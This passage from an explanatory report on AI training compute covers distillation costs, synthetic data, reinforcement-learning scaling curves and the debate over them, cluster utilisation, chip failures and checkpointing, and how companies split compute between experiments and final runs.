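Some problems in 4-bit runs have causes other than low precision. Nemotron 3 Ultra's training also diverged at one point, and switching to 16 bits did not fix it. In a comparison using a smaller model trained on a trillion tokens, *Nemotron 3 Super* reports about three times as many weight gradients of exactly zero with 4-bit training as with 16-bit, so more weights got no training signal from a given step. But the 16-bit version reached a similar number after 10 trillion tokens.

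### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. In the simplest form, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them token by token. The student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to tokens it did not choose. Either way, the student trains only on text the teacher wrote, so after making a mistake it may face a situation its training never covered.

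On-policy distillation avoids this by letting the student write. The student completes a rollout, including any tool calls. The teacher then reads the text in one forward pass and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. The software compares the two sets of probabilities and updates the student to reduce

**sum over all tokens of student probability × ln(student probability ÷ teacher probability)**

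This measure is called the reverse KL divergence. Suppose the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the teacher gives them 20%, 70% and 10%. The divergence is 0.63, and it would be zero if the two sets of probabilities matched. The update makes the student less likely to produce the first token and more likely to produce the second.

#### Signal per token

In RLVR, the pass or fail result for a 30,000-token rollout carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.47 bits on average if the model passes 90% of the time. *Scientific Agentic Intelligence via a Science-Aware Loop* (2026) describes a model trained with both RLVR and distillation, and explains that RLVR applies a single result to every action in the attempt, while the teacher in distillation scores each token separately.

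With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the teacher supplies 128,000 probabilities at each of the 30,000 positions. The student can learn where an attempt went wrong, and can learn even from tasks it always fails. One rollout per task is enough because the method doesn't compare rollouts within a group.

The difference in learning speed is much smaller than these counts suggest, because the two models' predictions already match at many positions. The teacher's probabilities also measure only agreement with the teacher, which may be wrong, whereas a pass from a reliable checker shows that the attempt succeeded.

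For a student and teacher with *N* active weights each, the student's generation takes 2*N* FLOP per token, the teacher's reading 2*N* and the update 6*N*. With the earlier assumptions of 5% utilisation for generation and 30% for everything else, the chip time is

2*N* ÷ 0.05 + 2*N* ÷ 0.30 + 6*N* ÷ 0.30 ≈ 67*N*.

In the earlier example, which discarded half the rollouts, reinforcement learning took 100*N*. It would take 60*N* if it used them all. Using a teacher therefore adds little chip time, and can save some when many groups would otherwise be discarded.

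#### DeepSeek's specialist teachers

Post-training for DeepSeek's previous series, V3.2, included a stage of reinforcement learning on a mix of tasks. V4 replaced that stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models, each of which first goes through its own reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, combining skills this way avoids the loss of performance that often comes with merging weights or mixing tasks.

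During distillation, some developers save memory by comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities only for the token the student generated. DeepSeek compares them across the whole vocabulary because the single-token method gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable.

Ten teachers the size of V4-Pro would take up nearly 9 terabytes even with 4-bit experts. DeepSeek keeps the teachers in shared storage and loads each one across many chips when it is needed. Storing the teachers' probabilities at 2 bytes each would take another 7.7 gigabytes for a 30,000-token rollout, or 3.9 terabytes for a batch of 512 rollouts. DeepSeek instead stores the output of the teacher's last layer, which is 7,168 numbers per token for a model like V4-Pro, and recalculates the probabilities during training. This takes about one-eighteenth of the space. Sorting the rollouts by teacher means a chip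 needs only one teacher's final matrix in memory at a time.

DeepSeek used over 40 teacher models to train V4.1-Flash, some with a different architecture from the student. Generation and training alternated on the same chips, and unfinished rollouts kept their caches and resumed after each update. The system can discard some rollouts that finish early to limit the bias towards short ones.

### What synthetic data costs

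Developers also use models to generate training text in advance. Generating a trillion tokens with V4-Pro would take 9.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute. At 5% utilisation, however, it would take about 550,000 H100-hours, or 6% of the chip time in the pre-training example. Generating a full training set of 33 trillion tokens this way would take twice as much chip time as training on it.

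Generating the training text takes a larger share of the compute when the student is small. Training a model with 5 billion active weights takes 30 billion FLOP per token, while V4-Pro needs 98 billion to generate that token. If the developer keeps only a quarter of the text, generation takes 392 billion FLOP per token kept. A developer can spread this compute across several models by training them on the same text.

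More generated text does not always help. DeepSeek removes poor machine translations and the output of weaker models from its pre-training data, because this text mostly repeats existing information and may do harm in long runs. Checking and filtering generated text can also require more forward passes.

| Method | What it saves | What it demands more of |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic per token | Memory for all the experts, fast links between chips |
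| 4-bit arithmetic | Time for matrix multiplication | Chips that support it, long stability tests |
| 4-bit weights in the generator | Memory and bandwidth | Extra training to adapt the model to rounding |
| On-policy distillation | Rollouts that would teach nothing | Training, storing and running the teachers |
| Synthetic data | Human-written text | Chip time for generation, filtering |

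## How much does more reinforcement learning compute buy?

More reinforcement learning usually makes a model better, but each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the last, and the gains from any one training recipe eventually level off. This mattered little in early 2025, when reinforcement learning took a few per cent of pre-training compute and a tenfold increase would still have left it below pre-training. Some developers now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, so another tenfold increase would raise total training compute several-fold.

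### What developers spend

DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 100,000 H800-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues give as 3.75% of its pre-training compute, measured in chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says pre-training the base model took 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.66 million hours for 14.8 trillion. If reinforcement learning ran at 10% utilisation and pre-training at 30%, the share in FLOP would be about 1.25%. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of training the finished R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

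The share then rose quickly. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) cites a chart from the July 2025 launch of Grok 4 in which reinforcement learning appears to use about as much compute as pre-training. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model it had used for Composer 1, and that post-training took more compute than pre-training the base model. According to Cursor's product page, *Composer*, 85% of the compute for the later Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5.

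| Model | What the figure covers | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training, in chip-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning, in chip-hours | 3.75% |
| Grok 4 | Reinforcement learning, from a launch chart | about 100% |
| Composer 1.5 | All post-training | over 100% |
| Composer 2.5 | All training by Cursor | about 570% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Cursor's figure for Composer 2.5 probably includes continued pre-training on code, as Composer 2's training did. The company does not say whether it counts FLOP or chip-hours. Cursor also builds on models that other companies pre-trained, and it concentrates on coding. A developer that pre-trains its own much larger general model would need far more reinforcement learning to reach the same ratio. In November 2025 Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had almost reached equal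 shares.

### A curve with a ceiling

The most thorough public study of the returns is the one by Khatri and colleagues, from October 2025. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, most of them to train a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. A typical run had 80 chips, with 64 generating rollouts and 16 updating the weights. Every 100 steps, the model attempted 1,000 problems that the team had kept out of training, 16 times each. The average pass rate on these problems followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

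**pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)**

Here *C* is the compute spent so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling, which the model approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Suppose a model starts at 25% and its ceiling is 65%, so the possible gain is 40 points. The table shows this example with *B* = 1 and also lists the shares for *B* = 1.7, the value from the study's longest run.

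| Compute spent | Share of possible gain, *B* = 1 | Pass rate, *B* = 1 | Share of possible gain, *B* = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 9% | 28.6% | 2% |
| C_mid | 50% | 45.0% | 50% |
| 10 × C_mid | 91% | 61.4% | 98% |
| 100 × C_mid | 99% | 64.6% | over 99.9% |

With *B* = 1, the first tenfold increase in compute past the midpoint adds 16 points and the next adds 3. With the steeper curve, the first tenfold increase achieves almost all of the remaining gain.

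To test whether the curve can predict a longer run, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the 8-billion-weight model's training, leaving out the first 1,500, when the pass rate rises in a different pattern. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%. They then continued training to 100,000 hours, and the results stayed close to the prediction. A power law, the usual formula for pre-training, did much worse on the same data. It predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, or 74% if the fit started at 5,000 hours.

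The long run tested the prediction over only a doubling of compute, on a curve that was levelling off. A run with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, was a harder test. The team fitted a curve to 16,000 GPU-hours of training, and it still held when they extended the run to 45,000. Scout also overtook the smaller model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so the choice of base model can matter more than several doublings of that compute.

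Even the longest run was small by the standards of a large developer. A cluster of 10,000 chips could supply 100,000 GPU-hours in ten hours.

### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings they found into a recipe called ScaleRL. Two technical choices raised the estimated ceiling substantially.

One choice was the loss, the formula that turns advantages into weight updates. GRPO and DAPO can drop tokens whose probability has changed too much, while CISPO, which ScaleRL uses, keeps them and caps their importance weights. The other choice was to calculate the last layer with 32-bit numbers in both the generator and the trainer, whose probabilities differ most in that layer. This change raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

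Longer rollouts, larger batches and a larger model also raised the ceiling. Raising the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed learning at first but led to a better result. Smaller batches also performed better early on but then fell behind. A developer who compares recipes in short trials can therefore pick one with a lower ceiling, and longer training will not make up the difference.

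Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. These included PipelineRL's continuous generation and the methods for averaging the loss over tokens, scaling advantages and selecting problems. With the total batch size fixed, changing the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 made almost no difference.

The division is only approximate. When the team started from the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling. The version that went back to DAPO's loss did too, but it was slower, with *B* at 1.77 instead of 2.01. The 32-bit layer also made little difference to the small model in this test, though it still helped Scout. The rise from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore measures the change's effect on one weaker recipe, and a developer should not expect the same nine-point gain elsewhere. Many of the early comparisons also lasted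 only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some recipes became unstable beyond that, so their ceilings are less certain than the one from the long run.

### Beyond one set of mathematics problems

The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks. Khatri and colleagues tested two models, took nearly all their problems from one collection of 53,000, and measured progress on problems from the same collection. They also ran one joint test on mathematics and code, where the results followed similar curves, but left agent tasks to future work. The 64.5% ceiling is therefore specific to the model, recipe and problem set used, and the curve changes as a company adds harder tasks and new subjects.

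Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested predictions on a wider range of benchmarks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on mathematics and a second on mathematics with some coding. They fitted the first 200 steps with the sigmoid and with a simpler curve in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both curves fitted almost perfectly. They then trained to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning.

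So a developer partway through a run may not be able to tell whether the ceiling is near. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose the simpler curve in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* because most of their runs ended well before any plateau.

#### Reliability or new abilities

A higher pass rate can mean the model solves new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers distinguish the two by giving the model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@1024 is the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

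In most of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics, so the trained model solved a somewhat narrower set of problems more reliably. But on BoxNet, a planning task the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics alone raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

After training, the model used fewer strategies, with the average number of distinct strategies per question falling from 3.24 to 2.66 over 240 questions. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, though some of these strategies would presumably have appeared in a larger sample. These results suggest why training can make rare successes common on new tasks that suit the favoured strategy, but can also remove successes the model used to have on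 tasks that don't.

### Ord's comparison with inference

Developers can also spend compute on inference, when people use the model, by letting it write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Ord argues that a developer needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

The estimate comes from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition, against the logarithm of compute, and each covers a range of about 100. More inference raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. More reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points. Ord treats that as half the slope, so the same 60-point gain takes four tenfold increases instead of two:

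**10² = 100 for inference, 10⁴ = 10,000 for reinforcement learning**

Small differences in reading the graph change the answer substantially. At exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes a factor of about 4,300. Ord also checked a later OpenAI graph, which shows o1 and o3 rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases and implies a factor of about 7,400. He finds that o3, after ten times as much reinforcement learning, needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, which fits the rule. GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar factor, but this is weak support because OpenAI has not published how much more reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

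The argument about the training budget is more reliable than the exact ratio between reinforcement learning and inference compute. By Ord's rule, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute helps about as much as tripling the tokens used at inference, but how much it adds to the training budget depends on how much reinforcement learning compute is already used.

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pre-training | After a tenfold increase | Total training compute rises by a factor of |
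|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |

Early reasoning models were in the top row, so their gains took little extra compute. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps from another 10 or 100 times as much reinforcement learning, after which further gains of this kind would take far more compute. By the same rules of thumb, a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which is not feasible.

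Scaling reinforcement learning past an equal share of training can still save money for a popular model, because training is paid for once, while the extra tokens cost money at every use. Suppose the two stages of training cost *T* in total, split equally, and running the model over its lifetime will cost *D*. Doing ten times as much reinforcement learning adds 4.5*T*, while tripling the tokens adds about 2*D*, so more training is the cheaper way to get the same gain if *D* is more than 2.25 times *T*. Ord notes that frontier developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, but does not say how much more.

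### Epoch AI's reply and the evidence since

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure because the graphs have few points and come with little detail about how OpenAI made them, and because training methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. When those models came out, reinforcement learning was such a small part of the budget that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. In the ScaleRL experiments, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with GRPO, although at much smaller scale.

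Doubling the slope would change the conclusion, because reinforcement learning would then gain about as many points per tenfold increase in compute as inference does. A 100-fold increase in either would have about the same effect. The ScaleRL comparison cannot show that this happened at OpenAI, but it does show that the amount of reinforcement learning compute needed to match a given increase in inference compute depends on the training method.

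Epoch AI also argues that the inference cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach a similar score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold per year, but warns that small models may look better on benchmarks than in real work.

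Later results from developers give Ord's critics some support. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 share a base model, so the difference between them comes from what Cursor did afterwards. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, up from 61.7% for Composer 2, and 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 52.2%. Further training evidently still helped after post-training compute at Cursor had overtaken pre-training compute. But outsiders cannot calculate the gain per tenfold increase in compute without figures for both models, and better tasks or methods may explain part of the improvement.

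Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on training tasks both rose by a steady amount each time the number of training steps doubled, and that accuracy also rose on tasks the model had not seen. Meta penalised long reasoning during this training. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again to score higher. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce the compute needed per answer as well as increase it.

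Training and inference compute also interact. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights while limiting its rollouts to about 8,000 tokens. After training on one set of mathematics problems, the model scored 41.3 points higher on AIME than the original when both had 8,000 tokens to answer, but 22.3 points lower with 64,000 tokens. Many rollouts on hard problems had hit the limit during training, and the model had learned to stop early even when it had room to continue. Training on easier problems preserved the model's ability to use more tokens. A single exchange rate between training and inference compute cannot describe a case like this, where more training reduces the benefit of more inference.

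None of this evidence includes a published curve for a frontier model that is detailed enough to replace Ord's estimate. The figure of 10,000 is best treated as a rough description of OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025. Each tenfold increase costs more than the last, regardless of whether that figure is accurate.

### Pre-training changes the return

A better base model also gets more from the same reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues studied this with chess, because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models pre-trained on more games started higher and improved faster. The gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. A language model with 1 billion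 weights showed the same pattern after training on mathematical text. Sasha Rush likewise reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pre-training loss improved Cursor's later reinforcement learning.

With a small compute budget, the chess models did best when nearly all of it went into pre-training. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. In the simplified mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), that share also rises at first but then falls at large budgets, and pre-training always gets the most compute. Results from chess puzzles and simplified equations don't establish the best percentage for a frontier model, but both are evidence against putting every additional chip into reinforcement learning on an old base model. Cursor has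 made a similar choice in practice and is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI on Colossus 2, using ten times as much total compute as before.

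## How much training does a given number of chips deliver?

A given number of chips usually delivers much less training than their peak rates suggest. Reflection pre-trained its Beam model on 6,144 GB300s, and over the whole run the chips did about 14% of the arithmetic they could have done at full speed without a break. The final training run uses an even smaller fraction of a whole company's peak capacity, because most of the company's chips are running experiments or serving users.

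### From chips to FLOP

The compute of a training run is a product of six factors:

**training compute = chips × peak rate × utilisation × share of time running × duration × share of the fleet used**

The share of time running, which engineers call goodput or effective training time, counts only time spent on progress that is not later lost. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a value for nearly every factor.

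| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the job | 6,144 | – |
| Peak 16-bit rate per chip | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Average utilisation | 18% | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Share of time running | 77% | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Duration | 21.9 days | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The share of the fleet is 100% here because the first row counts only the chips in the job. As a separate check, the rule of thumb of 6 × active weights × tokens gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Beam, which has 23.4 billion active weights and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The two results differ by about 8%, which is good agreement for rounded inputs.

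A training run may not use every chip in its racks. Reflection used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares for less important work, so the racks for this run held 6,912 chips, including the spares.

Utilisation varies widely between runs. *Llama 3.1*, a set of notes, lists speeds for Meta's Llama 3 training that amount to 38–43% of the H100's 16-bit peak. Beam reached 21% when running steadily but averaged 18%, because it typically took 34 minutes after each restart to return to 90% of its normal speed. In later stages with longer texts, utilisation was 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. Part of that fall occurs because Reflection's figures leave out the arithmetic of attention, which was only about 2% of the total in pre-training but grows with the length of the text. The chips were therefore busier than 7.7% suggests.

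### What H100-equivalents leave out

H100-equivalents compare only peak 8-bit rates, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns against relying on arithmetic rates alone.

Beam shows that counting chips in H100-equivalents can greatly overestimate training speed. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, although its 16-bit peak is only 2.3 times the H100's. At 21% utilisation, each GB300 delivered about 470 trillion useful operations per second, only 1.2 times the 400 trillion that each H100 delivered in the full Llama 3 cluster. This comparison is unfavourable to the GB300 because Beam is a mixture of experts and has to move tokens between chips in every layer, which Llama 3 did not. But counting each GB300 as 2.5 H100s and assuming Llama 3's utilisation would have overestimated Beam's training speed by a factor of two.

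Nvidia's H800 counts as one H100-equivalent despite its slower links to other chips. Partly because of those links, Denain and Wu set their 15–35% range for pre-training utilisation below Epoch AI's usual default. At 25% utilisation instead of 30%, the same number of H100-equivalents delivers a sixth less training.

Comparing chips one by one also leaves out how many of them share a fast network. Huawei compensates for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, each with a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell. According to SemiAnalysis, the system reaches 300 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, almost double the figure for Nvidia's 72-chip rack.

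Slower chips can also have an advantage in memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia's chips have nearly three times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. A Huawei fleet with the same number of H100-equivalents as an Nvidia fleet should therefore have nearly three times as much memory, which is useful for generating rollouts. Nvidia has the advantage in software. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

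#### The estimate for Horinger

The comparison between Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2 depends on several of these assumptions. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) starts from satellite images of the cooling equipment. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined IT power of an estimated 286 megawatts. Three of them appeared to be running, based partly on coloured streaks that the cooling tower fans left in the images. Reports put rack occupancy in the area at about 76%, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts only 170 megawatts for those three.

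The images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from Huawei's sales over time, assuming that chips go into service four months after they are sold. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Each 910C counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents and each 910B counts as less, which gives a total of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

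That is 7% of the 1.11 million H100-equivalents that Colossus 2 had in mid-2026, with a range of 3% to 13%. Against Colossus 2's late-November figure, the central estimate is 5.5%. Horinger has about a quarter as many chips as Colossus 2 had in mid-2026, so the gap looks much smaller in plain chip counts.

The 7% is a ratio of peak arithmetic, and the ratio of training delivered could be higher or lower. Tom's Hardware reports that a group including Huawei has post-trained the full DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, so these chips can train a very large model. But 1,000 chips are less than 1% of the number at Horinger, and a job of that size is weak evidence of how well 100,000 would work together.

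### When chips fail

In ordinary pre-training, one failed chip stops all the others, because every step needs a gradient from every part of the cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one every 3.1 hours. About 78% had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. If each chip fails independently at the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every half hour.

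Other jobs had quite different rates. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report on a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure, for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. The last column scales each rate to 100,000 chips, assuming eight GPUs per server for the second row.

| Job | Measured rate | Interval at 100,000 chips |
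|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | one every 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Later Meta job, 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 50 minutes |
| Beam, 6,144 GB300s | 103 recoveries in 20.2 days | 17 minutes |
| Meta jobs on 1,024 GPUs | one every 7.9 hours | 5 minutes |

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. The half-hour figure is therefore a reasonable middle value, but a cluster with new or badly maintained hardware could fail several times as often.

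#### How often to save

To limit the damage, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimiser's numbers from which training can resume. Frequent saves take time, while rare ones mean losing more work when a chip fails. On average a failure comes halfway between two saves, so

**share of time lost ≈ save time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × time between failures)**

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

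**interval = √(2 × save time × time between failures)**

This rule, known as Young's formula, dates from 1974. If each save takes one minute and a failure occurs every 30 minutes, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 30) ≈ 7.7 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work then each take 13% of the time.

| Save time | Best interval, failure every 3.1 hours | Time lost | Best interval, failure every 30 minutes | Time lost |
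|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% | 7.7 minutes | 26% |
| 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 4% | 3.2 minutes | 11% |

Developers can make the pause shorter still by first copying the data to the server's ordinary memory, then writing it to permanent storage while training continues. In Salpekar and colleagues' system, a GPU needs about 60 milliseconds to fetch a gigabyte from ordinary memory. If copying in the other direction is as fast, 10,000 chips that share V4-Pro's 25.6 terabytes of training state would each save their 2.6 gigabytes in under a fifth of a second. The copy in memory is lost if the server fails, so another machine must hold the same data.

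#### Restarting 100,000 chips

The table leaves out restart time, which is longer on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues timed the stages of a restart on up to 98,000 GPUs. Finding replacement hardware can take five minutes if no spares are waiting. Setting up the network connections takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs. The first training step then takes several minutes, while a normal one takes 20 seconds. With a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to 10 minutes, training could run as little as 8 ÷ 18 = 44% of the time, before subtracting lost work.

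Their solution uses the multiple copies of the model that data parallelism already keeps. They divided 98,000 H100s into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a full copy. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, while the other 11 continue training. Once the group has recovered, it fetches the latest weights from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which all 12 copies are identical again.

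They estimate that all training stops for three minutes per failure and runs at 11/12 speed for seven more, while the group restarts:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%.

This is a projection from a single short test in which they shut down one group. The stalls in that test lasted about three minutes when the group failed and another 100 seconds when it returned, longer than the estimated three minutes in total. That estimate depends on two corrections they had not yet tested at full scale. With the measured stalls, the same calculation gives about 72%.

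Training with fewer groups also changes the amount of text in some steps. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs, using models with 3 billion active weights, and saw small fluctuations but no lasting difference in quality. They acknowledge that results at that size may not hold for the full cluster.

Smaller clusters do well with ordinary restarts. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports one of the best results.

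| Job | Chips | Share of time running | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 9,600 | 97% | three-month job |
| Later Meta job | 32,000 | 95–97% | recurring job |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | over 90% | pre-training |
| Beam, whole run | 6,144 | 77% | 21.9 days |
| Beam, after fixes | 6,144 | 92% | last 3.4 days |
| Meta, ordinary restarts | 100,000 | 44% | calculation |
| Meta, separate groups | 98,000 | 80% | calculation from one test |

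Beam had the smallest cluster in the table and the lowest measured share, so the quality of the software matters as much as the number of chips. The cluster was doing other work for 1.7 of the 21.9 days. Most of the remaining loss came from recoveries, which took a median of 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step. Reflection then changed its alert thresholds, checkpoint frequency and hardware checks, and the share rose to 92%.

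Two newer proposals reduce the time lost to failures in other ways. *Leto* (2026) restarts training in place on hardware that survived a failure. In an 80-minute test with eight failures, this cut the average recovery from 59 to 34 seconds and raised the share of time spent on effective training from 86.6% to 91.2%. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each part of the batch to several groups of chips, so that a step can finish even if some of them fail. The chips then do two to three times as much arithmetic, which is worthwhile only where restarts would otherwise take up most of the run. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, training took about half as long as with conventional duplication.

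Reinforcement learning is less fragile because the generator's copies of the model work independently. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which generation continues while the trainer recovers. When a fault took down several racks during Beam's reinforcement learning, only about 7% of the rollout groups in one batch were lost.

Chips that keep running but give wrong results are harder to deal with. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by such errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values.

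### How long a run can last

A developer can also get more compute from the same chips by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 models. It expects this growth to end around 2027, because a run longer than about nine months is worse than a shorter one that starts later.

The reason is that training methods and hardware keep improving. Epoch estimates that algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year and that chips deliver about 1.35 times as much arithmetic per dollar, for a combined gain of 4.05. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and must choose the methods and chips at the start. For a run of *L* years, the result is proportional to

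***L* ÷ 4.05^*L***

The numerator grows with the length of the run, and the denominator reflects how outdated the methods and chips are by the end. The best length is 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's central estimate from a range of 6 to 14 months.

The peak is quite flat. A six-month run achieves 94% of the best possible result and a three-month run 67%, so a developer gives up little by stopping well before the limit, and frees the chips sooner. The calculation also leaves out the new chips that developers can add during a run.

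### How much of the fleet trains the final model

Companies use far more compute for experiments than for training the models they release. Denain and Wu estimated how much of each company's spending on research and development compute went into final training runs.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
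| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their total spending when they listed on the stock market. Denain and Wu then estimated the FLOP behind each model released in a period shifted by one quarter, and converted it to dollars:

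**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

The shares in the table are rough, because a pre-training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs from $12 million to $56 million with their range for utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain, because training its video model Hailuo 02 could have cost $5 million or $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4–23.5%. This share is a lower bound, because the spending total still includes research on those models.

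The OpenAI estimate is no more certain. Epoch AI based the spending total on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The largest final run in the estimate was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That run cost $130 million (3% of the research budget) if all the low values were right, and $1.2 billion (24%) if all the high values were. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

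A training run can also take up a larger share of a company's chips while it is under way than its yearly share suggests. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to nearly 400,000 a year later, so it had perhaps 200,000 in mid-2024, when training GPT-4.5 may have occupied between a fifth and a half of them.

#### Users and the company's own research

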